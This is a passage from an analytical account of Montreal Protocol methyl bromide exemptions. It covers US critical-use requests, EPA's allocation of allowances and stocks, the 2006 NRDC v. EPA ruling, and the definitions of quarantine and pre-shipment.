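The United States also wanted its tonnage approved as a single total that it could move between crops as pests and markets changed. The parties instead listed an amount for each use, but asked governments only to "endeavour" to follow the list. They approved exemptions for 2005 only and put off the American proposal for three-year approvals.

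Decision Ex.I/4 set conditions on later requests. A nominating country had to:

- explain how it had judged whether alternatives were affordable,
- supply information on alternatives for a public database, and
- send a summary of each nomination, which the Secretariat would publish within ten days.

The committee would review nominations every year, and the Assessment Panel would design a common set of accounts for production, imports and exports under the exemptions. In the decision, the parties also asked for national strategies for ending critical uses. Most of these conditions made it easier to see what a country was doing, but none required it to request less the following year.

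The European Community and Japan had wanted the committee to review nominations by "a precise application" of the criteria. The United States objected, and the final text only tells the committee to apply them. At the close of the meeting the United States, speaking also for eight other countries, added that the committee should not apply any standard that the parties had not endorsed. The committee had said in February that it intended to change how it reviewed nominations. This was a reasonable point about who makes the rules, though it also protected countries that had benefited when the committee gave them the benefit of the doubt. Forty other states and the European Community signed a declaration that they would progressively reduce their own critical uses. (Malaysia joined both statements.)

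Pressure during the meeting could still change the figures. A representative of California's strawberry growers told delegates that the recommended amount was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the committee, immediately agreed. The European Community protested that this was unfair to countries whose growers were not in the room. Banks then said that he had only repeated the growers' figure and that the committee could not change its recommendations during a meeting. The American request went to the committee's next session. Spain, which also wanted more for strawberries, received its extra tonnage that week because the parties did not have to follow the committee's recommendations.

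### The move to yearly approvals

At their regular meeting in Prague in November 2004, the parties raised the United States' total exemption for 2005 from 35 to 37 percent of the baseline. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 16* (2004) records that they did not finish deciding the exemptions for 2006. They seem to have agreed on about 27 percent for the United States and left the rest undecided.

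The parties dealt with the remainder at a second extraordinary meeting on 1 July 2005. This time the president had a draft decision ready after informal consultations. The parties adopted it without changes and finished at 11:42 a.m., according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2005). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1* gave the United States another 1,177 tonnes for 2006, mostly for peppers, tomatoes and strawberries. Of this, 761 tonnes could be new and the other 416 had to come from stocks. If the amount from Prague could all be new, new supply for 2006 again came to almost exactly 30 percent of the baseline and would have stayed level for four years.

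The United States' allowance fell in 2007. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9*, which the parties adopted in December 2005, let the country use 6,749 tonnes, of which 5,149 tonnes, or about 20 percent of the baseline, could be new supply. The remaining 1,600 tonnes had to come from stocks, so this time the second cap held new supply nearly a quarter below the amount approved for use.

The 2007 figures are also a rough test of the argument over duration. In March 2004 the United States had proposed fixing its exemptions for three years, at 9,446 tonnes for 2005, 8,943 for 2006 and 8,425 for 2007. New supply would have been 7,659 tonnes in both 2005 and 2006, and 7,148 in 2007. Under yearly approvals, the United States received 1,676 tonnes less for 2007 than it had proposed, and its new supply was about 2,000 tonnes lower.

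The United States made part of that reduction itself. Its 2007 request was for only about 7,400 tonnes, roughly 1,000 less than in its three-year plan, and the parties then removed another 650. Under a three-year approval, the government might still have given up the 1,000 tonnes, but it would not have had to, and the 650 tonnes would probably have stayed in the exemption. An environmental group told the Montreal meeting that exemptions lasting several years would be a "blank cheque for the indefinite use" of methyl bromide. That overstates the case against a plan with falling amounts, but the plan would have allowed about a quarter more for 2007 than the parties approved.

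### What the United States requested and received

EPA later published the requests and approvals as shares of the baseline:

| Year | Requested | Tonnes | Authorised | Tonnes | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 9,921 | 37% | about 9,400 | 95% |
| 2006 | 35% | about 8,900 | 32% | about 8,200 | 91% |
| 2007 | 29% | about 7,400 | 26% | 6,749 | 90% |
| 2008 | 23% | about 5,900 | 21% | about 5,400 | 91% |
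| 2009 | 19.5% | about 5,000 | 16.7% | about 4,300 | 86% |
| 2010 | 15.7% | about 4,000 | decided in late 2008 | | |

The approximate tonnages are the percentages multiplied by 25,500. They can be off by about 130 tonnes where EPA rounded to a whole percentage point.

Two of the requests were originally higher. In its first nomination, the United States asked for 37 percent for 2006, and the 35 percent in EPA's table matches the reduced amount in the American draft of March 2004. For 2008, EPA's *2008 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* gives a request of 25 percent instead of 23. With the higher figures, the parties granted 86 percent of the 2006 request and 84 percent of the 2008 request. The five-year average is 91 percent with the lower figures and 89 percent with the higher ones, so both are consistent with EPA's statement that the country received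 about 90 percent of what it asked for.

Over those five years the parties authorised about 33,800 tonnes, a third more than the country consumed in all of 1991. The requests in the table total about 37,100 tonnes, so the international review removed about 3,300. That direct cut was small compared with the fall in the requests themselves, which dropped by half between 2005 and 2009. The yearly process may have contributed to that fall, because each government knew it would have to defend its figures again.

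### The American case

The United States argued that its farms depended on methyl bromide for reasons that a foreign reviewer could easily miss. Land was plentiful and labour expensive, so growers farmed large areas outdoors with machinery and chemicals, and greenhouses cost too much for most of them. They also raised more than a hundred kinds of fruit and vegetables, so they faced a wide range of pests, as well as the usual differences in soil, climate and local rules.

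The California strawberry growers made a more modest version of this argument in Montreal. They said they already used alternatives on more than 30 percent of their land, but that steep slopes, soil types and local restrictions made it hard to switch the rest quickly. The committee largely agreed. Banks said that no industry could change over in a single season, and that many nominations had been recommended only because regulations ruled out an otherwise available alternative.

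If these claims were true, approvals should have fallen at different speeds for different crops. They did. Here are the largest American uses, and turfgrass, as the parties agreed them in March 2004 for 2005 and in December 2005 for 2007:

| Use | Tonnes for 2005 | Tonnes for 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 2,865 | 2,065 | −28% |
| Strawberries (fruit) | 1,834 | 1,476 | −20% |
| Cucurbits (melons, squash, cucumbers) | 1,188 | 593 | −50% |
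| Peppers | 1,085 | 1,107 | +2% |
| Replanted orchards | 706 | 405 | −43% |
| Mills and food processors | 483 | 402 | −17% |
| Turfgrass | 207 | 78 | −62% |
| All uses, including smaller ones | 8,942 | 6,749 | −25% |

The approvals for peppers did not fall, and those for strawberries fell slowly, which fits the claim that some growers had real difficulty. The amount approved for cucurbits halved in two years. Either those growers found substitutes quickly or the first request overstated their need, and approvals alone can't show which. The comparison also leaves out the tonnage that the parties added for 2005 in Prague, so some of the reductions were probably larger than they look.

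Turfgrass was the weakest part of the American case. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported an original request of 352 tonnes for golf courses. The parties granted 207 tonnes for 2005 and 78 for 2007. The request for 2008 still had a chapter on turf, but EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* lists none. It is hard to believe that losing methyl bromide in 2005 would have significantly disrupted the turf market if the government could drop the use four years later.

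Wolverton found that EPA had probably overestimated the loss of yield for strawberries. This suggests that approvals for the crop fell more slowly than necessary, even if not every grower could have switched in 2005.

The United States also wanted a safety margin, because it had to estimate needs two or three years ahead and a wet season or a bad outbreak of disease could make the estimates wrong. It cited the exemptions for CFCs in asthma inhalers. Countries had at first received about 40 percent more than they used, but the surplus fell to about 10 percent after five years. Manufacturers had not produced the full amount when patients did not need it, so the margin had done little or no harm. The United States expected the same for methyl bromide.

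The uncertainty was real, but the same nomination gave a reason to doubt the conclusion. It suggested that companies had been able to stockpile methyl bromide while consumption ran below the treaty's limits. A company with a generous allowance could do so again, and methyl bromide that need not have been made would later reach the air. A margin for bad years is safer if it comes from existing stocks or is granted only after a government shows that a bad year has arrived.

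### The case against the exemptions

The European Community accepted that some growers needed more time, but it objected to the size of the exemptions and to the lack of any commitment to reduce them. In Montreal it proposed requiring each country's exempted amount to fall every year. Japan objected that such a rule would leave no room for emergencies, and the parties did not adopt it. The American totals fell every year anyway, by about five percentage points of the baseline. The lack of a rule therefore made less difference for the United States as a whole than the Europeans feared, though a binding schedule would have given growers and makers of substitutes a date to plan around.

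The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was the harshest critic. Its attorney David Doniger, who had helped negotiate the methyl bromide rules for the Clinton administration, accused the Bush administration of catering to agribusiness. NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* recalls that in 1997 governments and observers had expected "pinhole exceptions" for small uses that needed a couple of extra years. An exemption of 37 percent plainly did not fit that description. The United States could answer that the parties had written a fairly permissive test with no numerical limit. But many Article 5 parties also said in Montreal that they had expected only exceptional and minimal uses.

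Some of NRDC's figures do not match the official ones. It says the first American request covered more than 60 percent of the country's methyl bromide use, whereas the nomination came to 39 percent of the 1991 baseline. The two could be compatible if NRDC measured against a later, lower level of use, but it doesn't explain its figure. It also says the United States accounted for about 90 percent of all exemptions granted each year. That is true of the 2007 amounts in Decision XVII/9, though other countries could still add to them. For 2005, the American share was closer to 60 percent.

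Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) claimed that American consumption would rise in 2005, to 37 percent of the baseline. This confuses the two caps. The 37 percent cap included gas from stocks, while the Montreal decision had capped consumption, as the treaty defines it, at 30 percent. The claim would have been accurate for the original request, which assumed that no stocks would be left.

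NRDC was right that the uses would last much longer than a couple of years, but they did not become permanent. The United States stopped requesting exemptions for crops from 2016 onwards, and by then its only request was for about three tonnes to treat cured pork. NRDC credits the faster decline to the Obama administration, but the table shows that the decline was well under way before Obama took office. The request for 2010, which the Bush administration submitted in January 2008, was already down to 15.7 percent.

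### Competition and the developing countries

Both sides complained of unfair competition. According to Morrissey, American growers objected that farmers in developing countries, some of whom sold into the same markets, could keep using methyl bromide until 2015. Mexico, supported by Argentina and Guatemala, argued in Nairobi that exemptions for rich countries would make it harder for Article 5 parties to compete. In Montreal, one delegate remarked that growers in developed countries could make the same complaint, since the treaty's fund was also paying for improvements at farms that competed with theirs.

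The American growers were right about the general schedule, which allowed Article 5 parties 80 percent of their baseline in 2005. But some had gone much further. Colombia had used no methyl bromide since 1997, and others had signed agreements with the Multilateral Fund to stop well before 2015. They said they had signed on the assumption that developed countries would keep only small amounts, so for them the American exemption changed the terms after they had committed.

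In Montreal, the parties asked the fund to be flexible with any of these countries that missed a target in their early phase-out agreements, and to consider moving the final date back, though not beyond 2015. An early draft gave continued use in developed countries as the cause, but the final text mentions only unforeseen circumstances.

The dispute also held up further cuts in the developing countries. The parties were due to agree in 2003 on further cuts for these countries between 2005 and 2015, and the European Community had proposed a schedule. Several developing countries refused to discuss it until they knew how large the exemptions for developed countries would be. They said they could not persuade their farmers to move faster while farmers elsewhere were using more. In Montreal the parties agreed only to consider the matter, "preferably by 2006", and they never added an intermediate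 step to the treaty.

The American requests were probably not the only cause. In Nairobi, China had called the proposed timetable unrealistic, and some governments may have welcomed a reason to wait. The practical loss may also have been small, because the European Community expected existing projects to halve methyl bromide use in Article 5 parties by 2007 even without a new limit. But those projects bound only the countries that had joined them, and a new limit would have covered the others too.

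## From international allowance to national permits

After the Meeting of the Parties approves a tonnage, and before growers can buy any methyl bromide, the government must decide who may make or import it, who may buy it, and how much should come from stocks. In the United States, EPA had to justify each of these choices in public.

### The power to exempt

American law was at first stricter than the treaty and required EPA to end production in 2001. In October 1998 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to bar EPA from ending production before 2005, require it to follow the treaty's schedule, and allow it to exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". Before granting an exemption, EPA must consult the Department of Agriculture and take public comments. Under the Act EPA "may" grant exemptions but need not, so it can allow less than the treaty's parties permit.

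EPA issued the framework for its exemption system on 23 December 2004, nine days before the ban began. Of the 15,231 comments that arrived on time, 15,176 asked it to grant no exemptions. EPA went ahead because it had concluded that the growers it listed had no suitable alternative.

Each year then needed its own rule to set the quantities and update the list of uses. The full process took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. For the 2009 rule, the United States sent its nomination in December 2006, the parties decided in September 2007, and the rule took effect only on 30 April 2009 (Federal Register 2009). EPA estimates that companies make 55 percent of a year's critical-use gas in the first 15 weeks, so the busiest season was over before anyone had the final figure. The 2016 rule was on time, with an effective date of 1 January (EPA 2015).

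### Allowances for companies, certificates for growers

EPA gives its permits to companies, not farmers. A critical use allowance lets the holder make or import one kilogram of methyl bromide. A critical stock allowance lets the holder sell one kilogram of pre-2005 methyl bromide to a critical user. Both expire at the end of the year.

For 2005, EPA issued allowances for all 7,659 tonnes of new supply that the parties had permitted. Great Lakes Chemical received 61 percent, Albemarle 25 percent, Ameribrom 14 percent and TriCal less than half a percent, in line with their consumption in 1991. The shares were the same in 2009. Two commenters wanted EPA to use recent sales instead, but it did not have the data. An advantage of using 1991 consumption is that companies cannot inflate it to gain a larger share. But the method also gave established companies a free right to sell a scarce product,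 whose price rose 30 to 50 percent after 2004 by EPA's estimate.

Companies may trade allowances, but the Clean Air Act requires trades to reduce total production, so a company that transfers 100 tonnes of production allowances gives up 100.1 tonnes. Companies can also convert production allowances into stock allowances. EPA does not allow the reverse, because that could push new production above the parties' cap.

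EPA considered a separate cap for each of the 16 uses, to match the parties' list of tonnages. Four commenters supported this, mainly to protect small users and those who buy late in the year, while 28 preferred a single pool. EPA chose two pools for new supply in 2005, with 7,170 tonnes for soil and 489 tonnes for stored goods and buildings, and one pool for stocks. It said that it had no precise data on use by crop, and that under separate caps, methyl bromide left over from one crop could not go to pepper growers with a sudden outbreak. The crop tonnages agreed in Montreal therefore served as forecasts, and EPA's rule gave the United States most of the flexibility that the other parties had refused it.

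In 2004, EPA expected its data on each crop to improve. Five years later, Dow AgroSciences, which made competing fumigants, asked for separate caps so that methyl bromide would not just go to the users who could pay the most. EPA kept the two pools because it considered them simpler and more efficient.

What restrained growers was a list of eligible uses, each tied to a place and usually to a "limiting critical condition". These are some of the entries for 2005:

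| Use | Who and where | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Florida growers | Moderate to severe nutsedge, or karst |
| Sweet potatoes | California growers | Local limit on the fumigant 1,3-dichloropropene reached |
| Strawberries | California growers | Root or crown rot, nutsedge, the same local limit, or "time to transition" |
| Walnuts, dried fruit and beans | California storage companies | Need for fast fumigation, for instance before the holidays |
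| Turfgrass | Golf courses nationwide | Laying sod on new courses or renovated greens, tees and fairways |

A Florida tomato grower could buy methyl bromide if the farm lay on karst, limestone terrain through which chemicals can drain quickly into groundwater. A Florida grower with neither karst nor a bad nutsedge infestation could not buy it. A tomato grower on karst in Oklahoma could not buy it either, because nobody had applied on behalf of Oklahoma's tomato growers.

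Growers decided for themselves whether they qualified. To buy the gas, they signed a certificate under penalty of law, stating the crop, location, quantity and area. They also promised, with a few exceptions, not to treat the same crop in the same field with both critical-use gas and other methyl bromide in the same year. Suppliers could not sell without the certificate and had to keep it for three years. The system was cheap to run, and the trade already knew a similar procedure from quarantine sales. But an inspector would have struggled to disprove a grower's "reasonable expectation" of "moderate to severe" weeds, and the golf course entry describes a job without naming any obstacle to using something else.

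Public comments led EPA to correct some errors in the list. In its draft for 2009, EPA cited soil restrictions on 1,3-dichloropropene in Georgia and water-related restrictions in Maryland. Dow, which sold the product, pointed out that neither existed, and EPA removed them. The tonnage stayed the same because EPA had not counted any land as subject to those restrictions.

### The allocation for 2009

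For 2009 the parties agreed to 4,262.0 tonnes of critical uses in the United States. They permitted up to 3,962.0 tonnes of new production and imports, but a footnote in UNEP's *Decision XIX/9* qualified that figure with the words "minus available stocks". EPA used this formula to put a number on the footnote:

available stocks = stocks a year earlier − stocks sold since − reserve for a production failure

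The reserve existed because a single plant made all the country's methyl bromide. EPA estimated that significant imports would take 15 weeks to arrive if the plant failed, and that a failure at the worst time would cut a year's supply by 55.186 percent. EPA left this amount out of the stocks it treated as available, but nobody was required to store it.

| Calculation for 2009 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
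| Stocks on 1 January 2008 | 6,457.8 |
| Stocks sold during 2008 | −2,186.6 |
| Reserve (55.186% of 4,262.0) | −2,352.0 |
| **Available stocks, issued as stock allowances** | **1,919.2** |
| Critical uses approved by the parties | 4,262.0 |
| Available stocks | −1,919.2 |
| Critical-use gas left unsold from 2007 | −44.9 |
| Gas for research | −22.2 |
| **New production and imports, issued as use allowances** | **2,275.7** |

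New supply was therefore 43 percent below the parties' ceiling. The deduction for unsold gas stops companies from building up fresh stocks under the exemption. The research was mostly field trials in which scientists compared methyl bromide with an alternative, and EPA wanted them to use old gas.

EPA also considered a deduction for new alternatives. It estimated that iodomethane, a recently approved fumigant, could replace 262 tonnes of methyl bromide. But another alternative, 1,3-dichloropropene, was in short supply. It is a co-product of a chemical used in the plastics industry, and Dow had cut its output because demand for that chemical fell in the recession. EPA could not measure the effect of the shortage, so it made no adjustment in either direction.

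The result depends mostly on the size of the reserve. The Methyl Bromide Industry Panel, a manufacturers' group, wanted to reserve a full year's supply, which would have left only 9 tonnes of stocks available. Dow thought EPA's reserve was too large for such an unlikely accident. With no reserve, the 4,271 tonnes in stock would have covered every approved use without any new production. EPA chose a reserve between these extremes and acknowledged that it had not estimated how likely a failure was.

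Perversely, the formula also allowed an extra tonne of new production in 2009 for each tonne of old stock that companies sold in 2008 to growers outside the exemption. Such sales were still legal. EPA had first proposed 1,618 tonnes of new supply, expecting 4,929 tonnes to remain in stock. Companies reported 658 tonnes less, so EPA raised new supply by the same amount. Sales to growers outside the exemption had fallen from 1,519 tonnes in 2006 to 291 in 2007, but rose again in 2008. EPA expected new pesticide labels to end these sales from 2010.

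### What companies held when the ban began

At the end of 2004, when the United States had expected stocks to run out, companies held about 13,000 tonnes. That was 45 percent more than the total agreed in March 2004 for American critical uses in 2005, and ten times the 1,283 tonnes that EPA's framework rule drew from stocks. NRDC later wrote that three companies held the stocks in railway tank cars on sidings in California and Florida.

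At the time, the public did not know the total. NRDC asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in August 2004. NRDC (2004) could show only, from partial data given to Congress, that companies held at least 22 million pounds (about 10,000 tonnes). EPA had concluded that each company's holding was confidential but that the total was not. Companies then sued to block the release of the total, and EPA withheld it while the cases continued. EPA also kept secret how many stock allowances each company received. It had issued these in proportion to holdings, so anyone who knew the total and a company's share of the allowances could have worked out that company's holding. For example, a 10 percent share would have meant about 1,300 tonnes.

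In September 2006 the companies dropped their suits and EPA published the figures. The parties were about to meet in New Delhi, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide* noted that it would be their first meeting with the figures available. They had approved American exemptions for 2005, 2006 and 2007 without them.

| Year | Stocks on 1 January (tonnes) | Least amount from stocks under the parties' decisions | Stock allowances from EPA |
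|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 13,000 | 1,283 | 1,283 |
| 2006 | about 10,000 | about 920 | 1,136 |
| 2007 | 7,941 | about 1,600 | 1,915 |
| 2008 | 6,458 | about 770 | 1,730 |
| 2009 | 4,271 | 300 | 1,919 |

The row for 2005 shows the original allocation. That August, EPA authorised another 611 tonnes for critical uses, all of it from stocks.

Decision IX/6 allows new production only where stocks fall short, and NRDC took this to mean that companies had to use up their stocks first. EPA replied that not all existing stocks are available, because companies might be holding gas for quarantine customers, buyers abroad or growers who were still switching away from methyl bromide. Some onion growers in the Southeast told EPA they had not applied for an exemption because they planned to rely on stocks. EPA also argued that the parties had already settled the matter in Montreal with the double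 cap.

EPA was right that some stocks were already committed. But the 1,283 tonnes came from a political compromise and did not measure how much was available. In August 2004 EPA had proposed to calculate the available amount, but it later subtracted one cap from the other instead.

EPA's later formula gives some idea of what a calculation would have shown. Applied to 2005 with the same 55 percent reserve, it makes about 8,000 tonnes available from stockpiles and leaves a need for only about 900 tonnes of new supply. Using up 8,000 tonnes of stock in a year might have been impractical. But even with the full year's reserve that the industry wanted, the formula gives about 4,900 tonnes of new supply, while EPA allowed 7,659.

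Drusilla Hufford, who ran EPA's ozone programme, defended the stocks as a cushion against a sudden shortage and said they were shrinking by about 20 percent a year. Chemtura, by then the only American producer, wanted to keep at least a year's supply. NRDC's David Doniger thought a couple of months' worth was enough. He also accused EPA of adding to the stockpile, but the total fell every year. New production did slow the decline, because growers would otherwise have needed more of the stockpiled gas.

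### NRDC v. EPA

While the total was still secret, NRDC challenged the framework rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. It objected that EPA had:

- allowed the maximum new production without subtracting the stocks,
- let growers outside the exemption buy from those stocks, and
- approved all 8,942 tonnes of critical uses without checking whether growers could manage with less.

NRDC argued that the Clean Air Act permits exemptions only to the extent that they are consistent with the treaty, and that the treaty leaves decisions about critical uses to the parties, so those decisions must limit what EPA can do.

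The court first had to decide whether NRDC could sue. It initially dismissed the case because the risk to the group's members seemed trivial, but it reversed that decision on rehearing. By then, EPA put the added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at about 1 in 129,000, and an industry expert put it at 1 in 200,000. Those estimates implied two to four cases among NRDC's nearly half a million members, which the court considered enough to let the group sue.

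NRDC still lost. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on 29 August 2006, Judge Randolph (2006) held for the court that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". EPA's rule was therefore lawful even if it contradicted them.

Part of the reasoning was constitutional. If the decisions were law, Congress would have let an international body make law, or amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Courts prefer to read a statute in a way that avoids constitutional problems, and Randolph found it more plausible that Congress had accepted a continuing political commitment.

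Randolph also relied on the treaty's text. Article 2H provides that the parties will decide on critical uses, but it attaches no conditions about stocks or minimum amounts. He called this an "agreement to agree" and reasoned that the later decisions could not count as interpretations of the treaty, because it had no wording on these points to interpret. If the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he argued, nobody would think this had changed American traffic law.

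Finally, he noted that the parties had met in July 2005, after EPA's rule took effect, and had neither criticised the United States nor started the treaty's non-compliance procedure. Judge Edwards agreed with the result but relied mainly on the treaty's text. He stressed that the court had not decided whether a ruling by an international tribunal would bind American courts.

The argument about the parties' behaviour is the weakest. In July 2005 they did not know how much gas American companies held, so their silence is poor evidence that they accepted EPA's treatment of stocks. But EPA had announced the sales to growers outside the exemption, so the parties could have objected to those.

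The holding is also hard to reconcile with Article 2H, which allows no exemption without a decision by the parties. If decisions have no legal force, it is unclear why EPA could rely on one to permit 7,659 tonnes, or what would have stopped it from permitting 10,000. A court could answer that the treaty refers directly to the level of production the parties permit, and that only the extra conditions lack legal force. Parts of Randolph's opinion support this reading, but his conclusion is broader. Because EPA had stayed within the tonnage, the case did not settle whether that limit was binding.

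International lawyers objected to the ruling on different grounds. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), written soon afterward, questioned whether decisions by the treaty's parties are only political commitments. A country can have a legal obligation to its treaty partners that its own courts cannot enforce. On that view, Randolph could have ruled against NRDC without suggesting that the United States was legally free to ignore the conditions.

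The ruling left enforcement to international negotiation, unless Congress wrote the conditions into American law. NRDC sued again over the rule for 2007, and the same court rejected that challenge in January 2008, according to Wiley Rein (2008), the law firm on the industry's side.

Negotiation had some effect because each exemption lasted only a year or so. In September 2007, a year after the stock figures came out, the parties added "minus available stocks" to the American figure for 2009 and to no other country's. EPA adopted its formula that December. The pressure probably helped, though EPA had already drawn slightly more than the minimum from stocks in 2006, before the ruling and the disclosure. When the manufacturers' group complained that the 2009 rule drew far more from stocks than the parties required, EPA answered that the Clean Air Act says it "may" grant exemptions, so it could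 exempt less than the full amount. This discretion did more to limit new production than the treaty decisions could do in court.

### Accounting for stocks

The parties had agreed on a common reporting form, the accounting framework, in Prague in 2004. Governments that seek exemptions use it to report their stocks and what their companies have made, imported and sold for critical uses. In Decision XIX/9 the parties asked the Assessment Panel to keep publishing each nominating country's stocks before the yearly meeting of the Open-ended Working Group. They also asked each government with an exemption to report by 1 February on how it had applied the stocks test. The footnote that once applied only to the United States was later extended, and in UNEP's *Decision XXX/9*, which covers 2019 and 2020, it applies to Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa.

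The accuracy of these figures depends on each country's own records. For 2007, 57 American companies reported to EPA. In January 2008 EPA asked suppliers to name the distributors and fumigation firms to which they had sold critical-use gas, and found businesses that had never reported, 18 of which then did. Late reports also raised the figure for total stocks at the end of 2006 from 7,671 to 7,941 tonnes. The 270-tonne difference is almost as large as the minimum that the parties required the United States to draw from stocks in 2009. Neither decision provides for outside inspection of the stocks, and EPA's total excludes gas that growers have bought but not yet used.

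## What counts as quarantine or pre-shipment

Fumigators who treat cargo at American ports use methyl bromide, as strawberry growers do, but the fumigators' suppliers need no allowance to make or import it. Under EPA's January 2003 final rule, the fumigator signs a form stating that the gas is solely for quarantine or pre-shipment. The manufacturer then subtracts that gas from the production that counts against its allowances. The fumigator must also hold an official document, or a letter from the cargo's owner, citing the regulation that requires the treatment, but nobody has to send the letter to EPA.

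Because the parties set no tonnage limit for these uses, how much methyl bromide is exempt from the ban depends largely on what the two terms mean. A government that interprets them broadly can keep using methyl bromide for a purpose that another government has to justify to the Methyl Bromide Committee.

### The wording agreed from 1994 to 1999

The parties exempted quarantine and pre-shipment in 1992 without defining either. The freeze on developed countries was due to start on 1 January 1995, so those countries agreed on their own definitions in 1994. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/11* records that the Article 5 parties did not join them because they wanted more consultation, with a leading role for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and worried that a definition of pre-shipment could create new barriers to trade. They also expected their use of methyl bromide to grow.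 A year later all the parties adopted nearly the same wording in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/5*.

Under that decision, a quarantine application is a treatment to prevent "the introduction, establishment and/or spread of quarantine pests", or to ensure their official control. A quarantine pest must be potentially important to the area it endangers, and either absent from that area or present but "not widely distributed and being officially controlled". A common local weed therefore doesn't qualify, however much it costs growers. Because the definition depends on the area, a weevil that lives in every silo of the exporting country can still be a quarantine pest for a country that doesn't have it.

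Official control means control that a national plant, animal, environmental protection or health authority performs or authorises. Because authorisation is enough, private companies can do the work, and they usually do. The authority does not have to show that methyl bromide is the only treatment that would work.

Pre-shipment covers treatments against pests other than quarantine pests. In 1995 the parties defined these as treatments "directly preceding and in relation to export" that meet the plant-health or sanitary requirements of the importing country, or existing requirements of the exporting country. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XI/12* tightened the definition in 1999. The treatment must now take place within 21 days before export and meet an official requirement, meaning one that a national authority performs or authorises. These authorities include those responsible for stored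 products, which are not on the list for quarantine.

A shipment of wheat shows how the definitions divide up the same physical job:

| Reason for fumigating the wheat | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The importing country has no khapra beetle, a grain pest, and requires treatment against it | No fixed period | Quarantine, not counted |
| The importing government requires treatment against common grain insects | 10 days before export | Pre-shipment, not counted |
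| The same requirement | 30 days before export | Counted |
| Only the sales contract requires treatment | 10 days before export | Counted |
| The owner wants to keep common insects down in storage | Any time | Counted |

Since 2005, developed countries have needed a critical-use exemption or old stocks for treatments like those in the last three rows. The dose and emissions could be the same in all five rows.

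The definitions have been stable since 1999. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Quarantine and Pre-Shipment*, an index of the parties' decisions, lists nine later decisions, up to 2022. Their titles concern reporting, stocks, cooperation with plant-health bodies and efforts to reduce use.

### What each government decides for itself

Each party classifies its own treatments without a nomination or a vote, and the classification does not expire. In Decision VII/5, the parties urged all countries to avoid methyl bromide "wherever possible" and to capture and recycle it where they could, but did not make either a condition of the exemption. EPA said in 2003 that the exemption has no "critical need" requirement and applies whether or not alternatives exist.

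Congress reinforced the difference by writing that EPA "may" exempt critical uses but "shall" exempt quarantine and pre-shipment treatments to the extent consistent with the treaty. EPA's main choice on quarantine was therefore how to interpret the definitions.

In 1999 the Methyl Bromide Industry Panel, which represented manufacturers, gave EPA a legal memorandum arguing that the agency did not have to follow the treaty parties' later decisions, because Congress had tied the exemption only to the treaty's single sentence on quarantine and pre-shipment. In its interim rule of July 2001, EPA replied that international law treats later agreements between the parties as a guide to what a treaty means. It also pointed out that Congress had referred to the treaty's quarantine and pre-shipment "provisions", in the plural.

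In 2006 the federal appeals court refused to treat the parties' decisions on critical uses as law, partly because the treaty had no wording for the parties to interpret. EPA's argument is stronger for quarantine, because the treaty contains the phrase "quarantine and pre-shipment applications", which needs interpretation.

EPA accepted the definitions in 2003 and then read several phrases broadly:

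- "National" authorities include state, tribal and local ones, so a county can create a quarantine use.
- A treatment qualifies even if the regulation lists methyl bromide as one of several options.
- For exports, it is enough that the foreign country wants goods free of quarantine pests, even if it names no treatment.
- An "existing" requirement of the exporting country is any requirement in force when the fumigation takes place.

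The first of these had some international support, because the Assessment Panel had recommended including trade within a country. The second has more effect on how much methyl bromide is used. EPA considered limiting the exemption to cases where methyl bromide was the only listed treatment, but commenters said that climate and other local conditions affect how well treatments work. That is a good reason to allow methyl bromide where the other treatments fail, but EPA's rule also allows it where they would work.

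EPA's reading of "existing" leaves the word with almost no effect. The agency had considered a cutoff date, such as the day in December 1999 when the parties adopted the definition. All eight commenters who addressed this preferred no cutoff, partly because a new pest might require a new rule. But without a cutoff, a government can create an exempt pre-shipment use at any time by writing a requirement for it. Importing countries could do that even with a cutoff, because the parties never limited them to existing rules.

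All 12 comments on the scope of the quarantine exemption asked for the broadest option, whereas almost all comments on the critical-use rule in 2004 opposed any exemption. EPA still refused some requests. When commenters called the 21-day limit arbitrary, EPA answered that without a limit, somebody could claim that fumigating a field was pre-shipment because the crop would eventually be exported. EPA also excluded routine fumigation of mills, pasta factories and stored food. The insects there are usually native or long established, and the food isn't being shipped.

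### Grain and logs for export

The standard example of pre-shipment treatment is fumigating grain for export because the buyer's government requires it. The text covers this if the timing is right, but people disagree about what makes a requirement official. In notes from 1998, which EPA adopted, the Assessment Panel excluded "informal or purely contractual or commercial arrangements". This exclusion is easy to apply when the buyer is a private miller, but harder when a state grain agency is both the buyer and an arm of the government, because the same demand could appear in a contract and in a regulation.

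Some exporters also fumigate as a precaution, because inspectors at the destination will fumigate if they find too many insects, and this later treatment could damage the cargo more. EPA allowed the exemption where the earlier treatment met an official requirement. A plant-health certificate alone is not enough, because an exporter may need one for cargo that no quarantine rule covers.

Export logs usually fall under quarantine. If an importing country lacks a particular wood-boring insect and requires exporters to kill it, the treatment closely fits the definition. Treatment required for common insects can qualify as pre-shipment if it is done within the 21 days. The place of fumigation can also matter. In 2001 EPA exempted treatment at sea that met the importing country's quarantine rules. In 2003 it withdrew the exemption for American exports treated outside US jurisdiction, so logs fumigated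 in mid-ocean no longer qualified, even if the same treatment at the dock could have.

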